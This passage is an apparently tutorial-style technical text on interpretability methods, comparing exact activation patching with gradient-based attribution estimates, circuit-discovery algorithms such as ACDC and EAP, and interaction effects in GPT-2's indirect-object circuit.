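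Suppose a head outputs two numbers, (1, 0) in the target run and (3, −1) in the source run, and the slopes of the logit difference with respect to them are 0.5 and −1. The estimated effect of patching is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. If everything after the head is linear, this estimate equals the measured effect.

Now suppose the patch changes where a head attends. A head scores each position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two positions, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where *s* is the difference between their scores. Let the logit difference be 4 times this weight. In the target run *s* is 6 and the weight is 0.998. The patch lowers *s* to −2 and the weight to 0.119, so the exact effect is 4 × (0.119 − 0.998), or −3.51. The slope of the logit difference at *s* = 6 is 0.0099, and multiplying it by the change of −8 gives an estimate of −0.08, about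 45 times too small. This failure is called saturation, and it happens because the weight at *s* = 6 is so close to 1 that the curve is almost flat.

In the opposite direction, from *s* = −2 to *s* = 6, the slope at the start is 0.42, so the estimate is 3.36. The exact effect is 3.51. The choice of run for computing the gradient can therefore determine whether a component appears on the map.

Nanda compared estimates with exact patches on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs of heads and most layers, and for the vectors inside heads, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. One reason is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each component. The accuracy of an estimate therefore depends on the size of the change relative to the whole stream, and replacing the whole stream is the largest change possible.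 The approximation works best for small components, which are also the ones too numerous to patch exactly.

### Finding the components that the estimate misses

An estimate that is too large does little harm, because an exact patch on that component will correct it. An estimate near zero for an important component is worse, because nobody will check that component. Kramár and colleagues therefore made two changes to attribution patching in their improved version, AtP*, to reduce the number of important components with low estimates.

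The first deals with saturated attention. A head computes its scores from a query vector at the position it writes to and a key vector at each position it reads from. When the patched component is a query or a key, AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after that. In the example above, the weight changes by −0.878 and the slope with respect to the weight is 4, so the estimate becomes −3.51, which is exact. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

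The second change deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 3.0 directly and lowers it by 2.7 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.3. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 3.0 − 2.97 = 0.03, a tenth of the true effect. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the absolute values of the results. In a 12-layer model where one layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer gives 3.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.03. AtP* divides the total of 3.3 by 11 and gets 0.3. The exact match is a coincidence, but the neuron no longer looks unimportant.

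Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models, a family of open research models, with up to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt pair about countries and cities, most of the improvement for attention components came from recalculating the attention weights. Blocking layers found a few neurons with large effects that would otherwise have been missed. This helped less over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another. They therefore recommend the full method for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the recalculated attention weights for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

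They also give a way to bound the effects that the estimates missed. The experimenter sets aside the highest-ranked components, patches random subsets of the rest, and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among the remaining components. The test assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up.

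### Estimating connections and searching for circuits

GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 connections, or edges, by the usual count. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which searches these edges using exact patches.

1. Start with the whole network and choose a threshold.
2. Take the component nearest the output and replace one of its incoming edges with the value from the corrupted run.
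3. If the KL divergence from the full model's output rises by less than the threshold, leave that edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Test the remaining incoming edges in the same way, then move to the next component back.

ACDC's search is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders a removal. It tests each edge with earlier removals still in place, so an edge's score depends on which others are already gone. On a task that involves completing a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It was less dependable elsewhere, and in one case the order of testing changed the result. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

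Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to score every edge. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, takes the absolute value as the score, and keeps the highest-scoring edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the results with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, and EAP matched them better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. ACDC tests each edge once, so its number of runs grows at most with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as the paper states. That is still far more than the fixed number of passes EAP needs.

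EAP did well even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the task of completing Python documentation, exact patching explained only 27% of the variation in the estimates, which were on average about twice as large as the exact effects. Syed and colleagues therefore suggest using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to search the rest. EAP also can't use KL divergence from the clean run as its measure. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the clean run, so every slope is zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

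*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients. It moves the network in steps from one run towards the other and averages the gradients along the way. In the saturation example, averaging the slope at the midpoints of five equal steps gives −3.55, close to the exact −3.51. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass. Because all the edges change together, each edge's score also reflects the partly changed state of the others.

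Another weakness of choosing edges by individual scores is that the highest-scoring edges may not join up into a path from the input to the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with ACDC at equal circuit size in models with more than 160 million parameters. Circuits from EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, and those from ACDC recovered 79–99%. This result does not contradict the earlier comparison by Syed and colleagues, which measured agreement with known circuits and not whether a circuit works by itself.

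A third approach learns which edges to keep. It gives each edge a number, called a mask, that is 0 when the edge has its clean value and 1 when it has its corrupted value. *how to do patching fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how to do this efficiently. A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the software can patch an edge by taking the difference between the corrupted and clean outputs of its source, multiplying it by the mask, and adding the result to that input. One operation can handle all the edges entering a component.

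The post also proves that the slope of the output with respect to an edge's mask, measured at 0, equals that edge's attribution score. Training the masks by gradient descent therefore starts from the attribution scores and then updates them as other edges change. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used trained masks on CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters, and found circuits that matched the model's performance with 0.04% of its edges.

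### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching uses the same formula as attribution patching but computes the slopes differently. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules for computing them from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer. The rules treat parts of each nonlinear step as constants during the backward pass.

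- In layer normalisation, the number that the model divides by stays fixed.
- A GELU activation function multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The rule holds the factor fixed.
- In attention, the weights stay fixed and only the content that the head moves can vary.
- Where a layer multiplies two signals, the rule gives each of them half of the relevance.

The sweep still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. On 100 indirect-object prompts, the correlation with exact patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The largest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where ordinary gradients do worst. A high correlation means that the estimates rise and fall with the exact effects, but the estimates may still be too large or too small.

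Because the attention rule treats attention weights as constant, it gives an estimate of zero for any change that acts only by moving attention. In the saturation example, the estimate would be 0 instead of −3.51. Relevance patching with this rule is therefore a poor choice for queries and keys, which affect the output only through the attention weights.

### Measuring the error and correcting it

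None of these methods tells the experimenter which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, address this by calculating the next term of the approximation. With *δ* = *a*′ − *a*, Taylor's theorem gives

exact effect = ∇*f*(*a*) · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. *H*, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change as the activation moves. The second term corrects for curvature along the direction of the patch. If the curvature changes smoothly, the remainder is at most *L*‖*δ*‖³/6, where ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the patch and *L* is the upper limit on how fast the curvature can change.

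The curvature could come from the patched component or from the layers after it. Zhang and Wang found that, for MLP neurons, curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps downstream of the patch.

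The choice of activation still affects how accurate the estimates are. In Pythia-410M, estimates for neurons had a median error of 35.2% when the patch replaced the value before the activation function, and 4.3% when it replaced the value after it. An exact patch has the same effect at either place if the values match, so it is better to estimate the effect after the function.

Zhang and Wang divide the correction by the first estimate to get a reliability score:

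*R* = |*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / (2 |∇*f*(*a*) · *δ*|)

A score far below 1 means curvature barely changes the estimate. A score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. In the saturation example, the correction is −0.31 and the estimate is −0.08, so *R* is about 4.

For an activation of 4,096 numbers, *H* has almost 17 million entries, but the software can calculate the product *Hδ* without building *H*. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with *δ*, and differentiates the result. This Hessian-vector product takes two backward passes.

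For large patches, the method can divide the path into *K* equal steps and recalculate both terms at the start of each. The bound on the remainder then shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*². In the saturation example, the reliability score correctly flags the bad estimate, but one step improves it only from −0.08 to −0.39. Five steps give −3.68, close to the exact value of −3.51.

In the full routine, the experimenter estimates every component's effect by attribution patching, calculates *R*, and corrects only the components whose *R* is above a threshold such as 0.1 or 0.3.

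The following table gives the results for attention heads when Zhang and Wang corrected every head. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
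| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that the curvature at the starting point is a bad guide to the rest of the path. One step overshoots and more than doubles the error, and five steps leave it only slightly below its original value. It is therefore risky to use a single step without checking the result against some exact patches.

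The correction hardly helps on factual recall, however many steps it uses. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on each head separately, a method that must converge on the exact effect as the number of points grows. With ten points, it left an error of 40.57% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, and the five-step correction left 40.66%. In Pythia-410M the figures were 63.91% and 64.41% respectively. If curvature along the path were the whole problem, both methods should have removed most of the error. They agree closely with each other but not with the exact patches, which suggests another cause. The gradient calculation and the exact patch may have made slightly different interventions.

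The reliability score works moderately well as a warning. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. The score performed much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects, which matter least. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every head, with 28% of the compute.

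Correcting the estimates can make little difference to which heads are identified as important. On the same task, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects, and the corrected estimates found all 20. Attribution patching underestimated head 4.11, which ranked 27th by that method but 7th by exact patching. The head's reliability score of 1.32 clearly flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

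The computation required also weakens the case for the correction. Correcting one head in isolation takes a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas patching that head exactly takes one forward pass. The correction saves work only if one calculation serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by taking the product for all components at once, but each component's share then includes terms for its interactions with the others, which are absent when a component is patched alone.

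They report that integrated gradients on each head of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task, and that the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. Integrated gradients needs ten forward and ten backward passes per head, which is about 30 times the compute of exact patching. An exact sweep of the heads should therefore take roughly 20 GPU-hours, about the same as the correction. Once the score has flagged a head, it is usually better to patch that head exactly than to apply the correction.

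Zhang and Wang also report a smaller error than AtP* on heads in Pythia-410M, 1.0% against 2.9%. But they wrote their own version of AtP*, and their description of it differs from the original. In their version, the second change suppresses gradients from components that the patch pushes into a different region of their activation function, whereas Kramár and colleagues block one layer at a time, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

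### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Exact patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the errors in the estimates for many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, measures and removes this shared error.

The sweep runs up to 256 exact patches per layer. It ranks the layer's neurons by estimated effect, divides the ranking into eight equal groups, and draws a small sample evenly from them. It patches the sampled neurons exactly, subtracts each neuron's estimate from its exact effect, and adds the median difference to every unchecked estimate. It uses the remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

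Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with spending the same running time only on the neurons with the largest estimates. The table shows how much lower Guided-AP's average error was across all neurons in the three tested layers of each model.

| Model | Indirect object | Factual recall | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
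| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The even sampling is essential because neurons with large estimates have errors that aren't typical of the rest. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the others, the error rose in eight of nine settings and almost doubled on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B.

Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B, so ordinary checking works as well as Guided-AP for finding a short list of the most important components. Guided-AP is useful when an experimenter needs the sizes of many small effects, for example to add them up or to judge how widely a behaviour is spread.

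Guided-AP's second use is estimating average effects over many prompts. A component tends to have a similar error on each prompt, so exact patches on earlier prompts can predict its error on later ones, even if the cause is unknown. Zhang and colleagues added each head's mean past error to its average estimate. For factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any exact patches on the new prompts, even though only 13% to 18% of the heads had a learned correction. Zhang and Wang's curvature correction achieved least on this task, but the comparison is loose because the two papers used different models for it.

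The correction does not always carry over. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it made the averages 52% worse. The method had measured each head mainly on prompts where that head's estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical. The correction gave no clear gain on subject-verb agreement. Where it did help, it needed 500 to 2,700 prompts to justify the exact patches it required. With fewer prompts, it was better to put the same effort into checking the largest estimates.

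### Hardware and software for very large models

The largest open-weight models do not fit on one GPU, and fast inference software makes their activations hard to access. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this problem for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on saved activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, so it modified SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. The project read activations and did not patch them, but the same obstacles apply to a sweep.

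- **Split weights.** Each of eight GPUs holds part of every layer, so a value on one GPU may be only a fragment. Goodfire read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results. A patch at that point has to change the copy on every GPU.
- **Merged prompts.** The server joins tokens from unrelated prompts into one long list and cuts long prompts into pieces. The software has to track which token belongs to which prompt, or a patch will land in the wrong place.
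- **Recorded instructions.** Servers often record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it for speed, which makes it difficult to insert a step that applies only sometimes. Goodfire turned this feature off.
- **Slow copying.** Moving activations off the GPU can hold up the model. Goodfire copied them to a reserved area of GPU memory first and let a separate process move them to disk.

Throughput was 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could process the 3 billion tokens in six hours, and the compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes.

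A sweep needs much less storage because it uses far fewer tokens. The activations of all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B take about 1.8 megabytes per token at 32-bit precision. Computing time is the larger problem, though good software can reduce it. At Goodfire's speed, 22.9 million runs of 20 tokens each would take about nine hours on one machine. To approach that speed, the server would have to apply a different patch to every prompt in a batch without slowing down significantly, which Goodfire did not attempt.

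Serving software is built only for forward passes. Attribution patching needs a backward pass, so it requires training software and enough memory to store every layer's intermediate values. For a very large model, this can make a moderate number of exact patches easier to run than a single gradient calculation. Kimi K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. A patch that changes which blocks are chosen makes the output jump, and the gradient doesn't capture that jump.

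Sweeps also take longer on models that reason at length, because each token of a reply depends on the one before, whereas the GPU can process many tokens of a prompt at once. Goodfire avoided most of this delay by generating the text first and then running the model over it as a prompt. Experimenters can do the same with patches if they measure the effect on a fixed transcript, but they have to generate text again to see whether a patch changes what the model goes on to write.

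Numerical precision also matters, because patching one neuron may change the logit difference by less than the rounding error of the 16-bit numbers that models commonly use. Zhang and colleagues ran their exact patches at 32-bit precision, and Zhang and Wang kept their gradients at that precision.

### Choosing between exact patches and estimates

The choice depends mainly on the number of patches and the size of each component.

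| What the sweep covers | Method |
|---|---|
| Residual stream or whole layers | Patch exactly. There are few of them, and gradient estimates are at their worst. |
| Heads, all positions together, up to about 100 prompt pairs | Patch exactly. In a model of 8 billion parameters this takes days at most on one GPU. |
| Heads at each position, or neurons | Estimate all of them, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. |
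| Edges | Estimate to discard most of them, then search the remainder with exact patches. |
| Average effects over thousands of prompts | Estimate, and correct the averages with exact patches on a random sample of prompts. |

A sparse autoencoder may have far more dictionary features than the layer has neurons, which can make patching all of them impractical, but few are active on any one token. In examples that Kramár and colleagues cite, 10 to 20 features were active for a layer of 500 neurons. Patching only the features active in at least one of the two runs may take little enough compute to do exactly.

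Checking the estimates requires two kinds of exact patch. Patching the highest-ranked components removes false alarms. Patching a random sample of the others, or random subsets of them, shows whether the estimates have missed anything large. Many studies patch only the highest-ranked components, so they would miss a component like the saturated head in the example above. If the random sample reveals large errors, the experimenter should recalculate the attention weights for queries and keys, average the gradient over several points, or devote more of the compute to exact patches.

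Estimates without any exact patches are good enough for exploration, such as deciding which layers or prompts to study next, but they are not enough to show that a component has no effect, because a near-zero gradient is only weak evidence of that. Safety arguments often need this kind of claim, for example that nothing outside a known set of heads can trigger a behaviour.

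## Why one-at-a-time scores can mislead

Even an exact patch changes only one component while the rest of the model stays on its original prompt. Denoising can miss a component in an AND arrangement, and noising can miss one in an OR arrangement. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

The circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small is a good test case because Wang and colleagues worked out by hand what its attention heads do and removed them both individually and in groups.

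### The indirect-object circuit

For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to output the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the names, discards the repeated one, and outputs the one that is left. They attribute it to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
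| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by another route, using the Previous Token heads' record |
| S-Inhibition (S for "subject") | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the final token and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
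| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Affect the answer more once the Name Movers are gone |

The middle of the circuit mainly carries the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with outputs from sentences where that position was different. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8% of that fall.

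They found the backup heads unexpectedly. To check whether they had missed any Name Movers, they knocked out all three at once by replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching with the three heads still knocked out, other heads now had large direct effects on the answer. They called the top eight of these "Backup Name Movers", although only four closely resemble the original Name Movers.

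### The interaction inside a noising score

Noising and denoising can give the same head very different scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show exactly how the two are related. Let *Y*(*p*, *h*) be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt *p* and one head's output comes from prompt *h*. There are four combinations of clean and corrupted, and so four runs:

noising = *Y*(clean, clean) − *Y*(clean, corrupted)

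denoising = *Y*(corrupted, clean) − *Y*(corrupted, corrupted)

interaction = noising − denoising = *Y*(clean, clean) − *Y*(clean, corrupted) − *Y*(corrupted, clean) + *Y*(corrupted, corrupted)

Denoising measures the "pure effect", which is the head's effect while everything around it stays corrupted. Noising measures the pure effect plus the interaction, the part that depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In both scores, a positive number means the head helps.

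They applied this to all 144 heads, using 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. The table gives average effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank among the 144 in brackets.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
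| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4th) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20th) |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62nd) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7th) |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144th) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144th) |

In the corrupted run, nothing else in the model favours "Mary" over "John", so restoring head 9.9 alone raises the logit difference by 2.575. In the clean run, other heads also favour "Mary" and later heads adjust to the change, so corrupting 9.9 lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Corrupting head 9.6 in the clean run even raises the logit difference, so an experimenter who used only noising would list this Name Mover among the most harmful heads in the model.

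The S-Inhibition, Induction and Previous Token heads show the opposite pattern. Their signal helps only if a later head can use it to choose between "Mary" and "John". The corrupted prompt contains neither name, so restoring the signal there has almost no effect. Ranking by denoising leaves eight of the nine Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction heads outside the top 26, so each score misses a different part of the circuit.

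These are averages over many prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the pure effect's standard deviation across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so a single pair could easily give a different ranking.

### When the two scores agree

The interaction depends on how far the patch moves the head's output, how far the change of prompt moves everything else that reaches the same point in the residual stream, and how sharply the later layers curve between these states. If *δ*ₘ and *δ*ᵦ are the two changes and *C* is the largest curvature in the region between the four runs, then

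|interaction| ≤ ‖*δ*ₘ‖ × ‖*δ*ᵦ‖ × *C*

If the later layers are linear over this region, the interaction is zero and the two directions of patching give the same score.

Both changes stay small when the two prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores is 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in one word, which is changed from singular to plural. On the indirect-object task, the correlation is 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names and 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation falls to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The lowest reported value is 0.10, for completing a span of years in GPT-2 XL.

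The map can miss heads even when the correlation is high. When the corruption swaps the two names, noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, although head 5.5 ranks second when the corruption uses unrelated names. Swapping the names makes the two prompts more similar, which removes most of the interaction but also hides heads that contribute almost entirely through interaction.

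Tests on artificial models can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Researchers often check their methods on transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a network's weights, because they know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A method that works on these models could still fail on a trained language model.

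### Removing groups of heads

Interactions also occur between heads that an experimenter patches together. For two heads or groups, A and B,

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

Corrupting head 8.6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and corrupting head 5.5 alone lowers it by 1.082. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so corrupting both lowers the logit difference by 1.793, which is less than the sum of the separate effects, 2.296. Head 8.6 relies on the position signal that 5.5 helps to produce, so corrupting either head has less effect when the other is already corrupted. All 36 pairs that combine an S-Inhibition head with a Previous Token, Duplicate Token or Induction head have a negative cross-interaction.

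Ablating two components with overlapping functions lowers the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a span of years, ablating MLP layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Scores for single layers therefore understate how much the two matter together.

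When groups are large, corrupting more heads can do less damage. Corrupting all 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting all 144 did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

This happens because only attention heads move information between positions. When all 144 heads carry values from a prompt with other names, nothing about "Mary" or "John" can reach the final token, and the model should have almost no preference between them. The logit difference then falls by about its starting value, which averaged 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' data. Corrupting only the circuit leaves 118 heads that still respond to the real prompt. Without the circuit, these heads push the logit difference below zero, towards "John". Corrupting them as well removes that push and raises the logit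 difference by 1.08. When the circuit is intact, corrupting the same 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they raise it only when the circuit is working.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested which backup heads change their behaviour when the Name Movers are knocked out. Head 10.2's noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2's went from −0.36 to 0.24. Three of the four that most resemble Name Movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) hardly changed. They contribute a little to the answer all along and, at least with this replacement value, do not compensate for the missing Name Movers. Wang and colleagues used averages for their knockout, so the two results are not directly comparable.

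The largest reported change is in Negative Name Mover 10.7, a head outside the backup group. It lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 once the Name Movers are removed. This change of about 1.5 is more than twice that of any backup head. Some of the apparent backup behaviour therefore comes from a head that no longer lowers the logit difference.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a different task, factual recall. When they removed a single attention layer, another layer compensated. They found this in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause, therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

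Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the right token's logit. If nothing compensated, removing the head would lower the logit by that amount, so

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

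Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, including heads with no attention or MLP layers after them. For those heads, self-repair comes from the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream slightly smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of that, and the smaller divisor increases the other contributions by 2%. They then gain about 0.3, which cancels more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide because self-repair varies so much between tokens.

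Another cause is neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so there is no fixed backup unit to switch off.

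Neither cause requires the model to have learned to repair itself. Self-repair is usually incomplete, which limits the harm to circuit discovery. The few components with much larger effects than the rest tend to stay above the threshold even after losing a good part of their score. Components near the threshold are more likely to be missed. On some tokens the repair exceeds the original contribution, so removing a helpful head improves the prediction.

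### Interactions that single patches cannot detect

Some interactions between components can't be detected by patching any single component. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) identifies which ones.

Suppose head B reads from head A, and the numbers *a* and *b* summarise their outputs. Both are 0 in the clean run, and when an experimenter patches only A, B recomputes to *b* = *a*. Suppose also that a formula predicting the model's output includes the term *a*(*b* − *a*). Patching only A to 2 moves B to 2 as well, so the term is 2 × (2 − 2) = 0. Patching only B to 5 leaves A at 0, so the term is again 0. Patching both, A to 2 and B to 5, makes the term 2 × (5 − 2) = 6. The formula therefore fits single-patch results equally well with or without the term, and only patching both heads can show the difference.

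This example assumes that B responds linearly to A. With linear connections and formulas up to degree three, single patches leave 30.0% of the possible dimensions undetermined for two components and 71.4% for five. Single patches miss less with other connections. If there is normalisation between the two components, they can miss only terms of degree five or higher, and if there is a softmax, they can't miss any polynomial terms.

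Real connections are not exactly linear. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single patches could always detect cubic interactions to some extent. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted from each connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components as when they patched only one.

They then tested whether one head's effect stays the same when another head changes. For replacement outputs *u* for A and *v* for B, they calculated

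*T* = *Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, clean) − *Y*(clean, *v*) + *Y*(clean, clean)

*T* is zero if B has the same effect whether A is clean or changed. Ordinary patching usually gives only the last two of these runs, because B recomputes whenever A changes. For each pair of replacement values, the test therefore needs two more runs with B's output fixed by hand.

Kadu and colleagues applied it to the connection from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size. This figure averages over many replacement values, and the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the size of the change stayed within both limits for all eight sentence templates.

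The result is reassuring but narrow. S-Inhibition heads act by changing where the Name Movers attend, and hence what they write. The test fixes what the Name Movers write, so it measures only how the two outputs combine afterwards. It is therefore compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found by changing the whole prompt and letting later heads recompute. Kadu and colleagues call their result exploratory because the replication also had to compare these heads with early heads that have no known role in the task. That comparison was inconclusive because most effects among the early heads were too small to separate from numerical noise.

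A cubic formula fitted to predict *T* from single patches had a typical error of 7.45 logits, whereas assuming *T* = 0 gave an error of 0.010. Anyone who needs to know how two components combine should run the missing patches.

### States that the model never reaches by itself

A patch can also produce the expected answer through a route that the model does not normally use. The clearest examples come from patching a single direction within an activation. If *v* is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the experimenter measures how far the source and target activations extend along *v* and adds the difference to the target:

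patched activation = target + (*p*(source) − *p*(target)) × *v*

A toy network outputs its input *x*. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1, so only the third unit carries the signal to the output. Patching from a source input of 5 into a target input of 1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's answer, although neither of the units the patch changed normally carries anything to the output.

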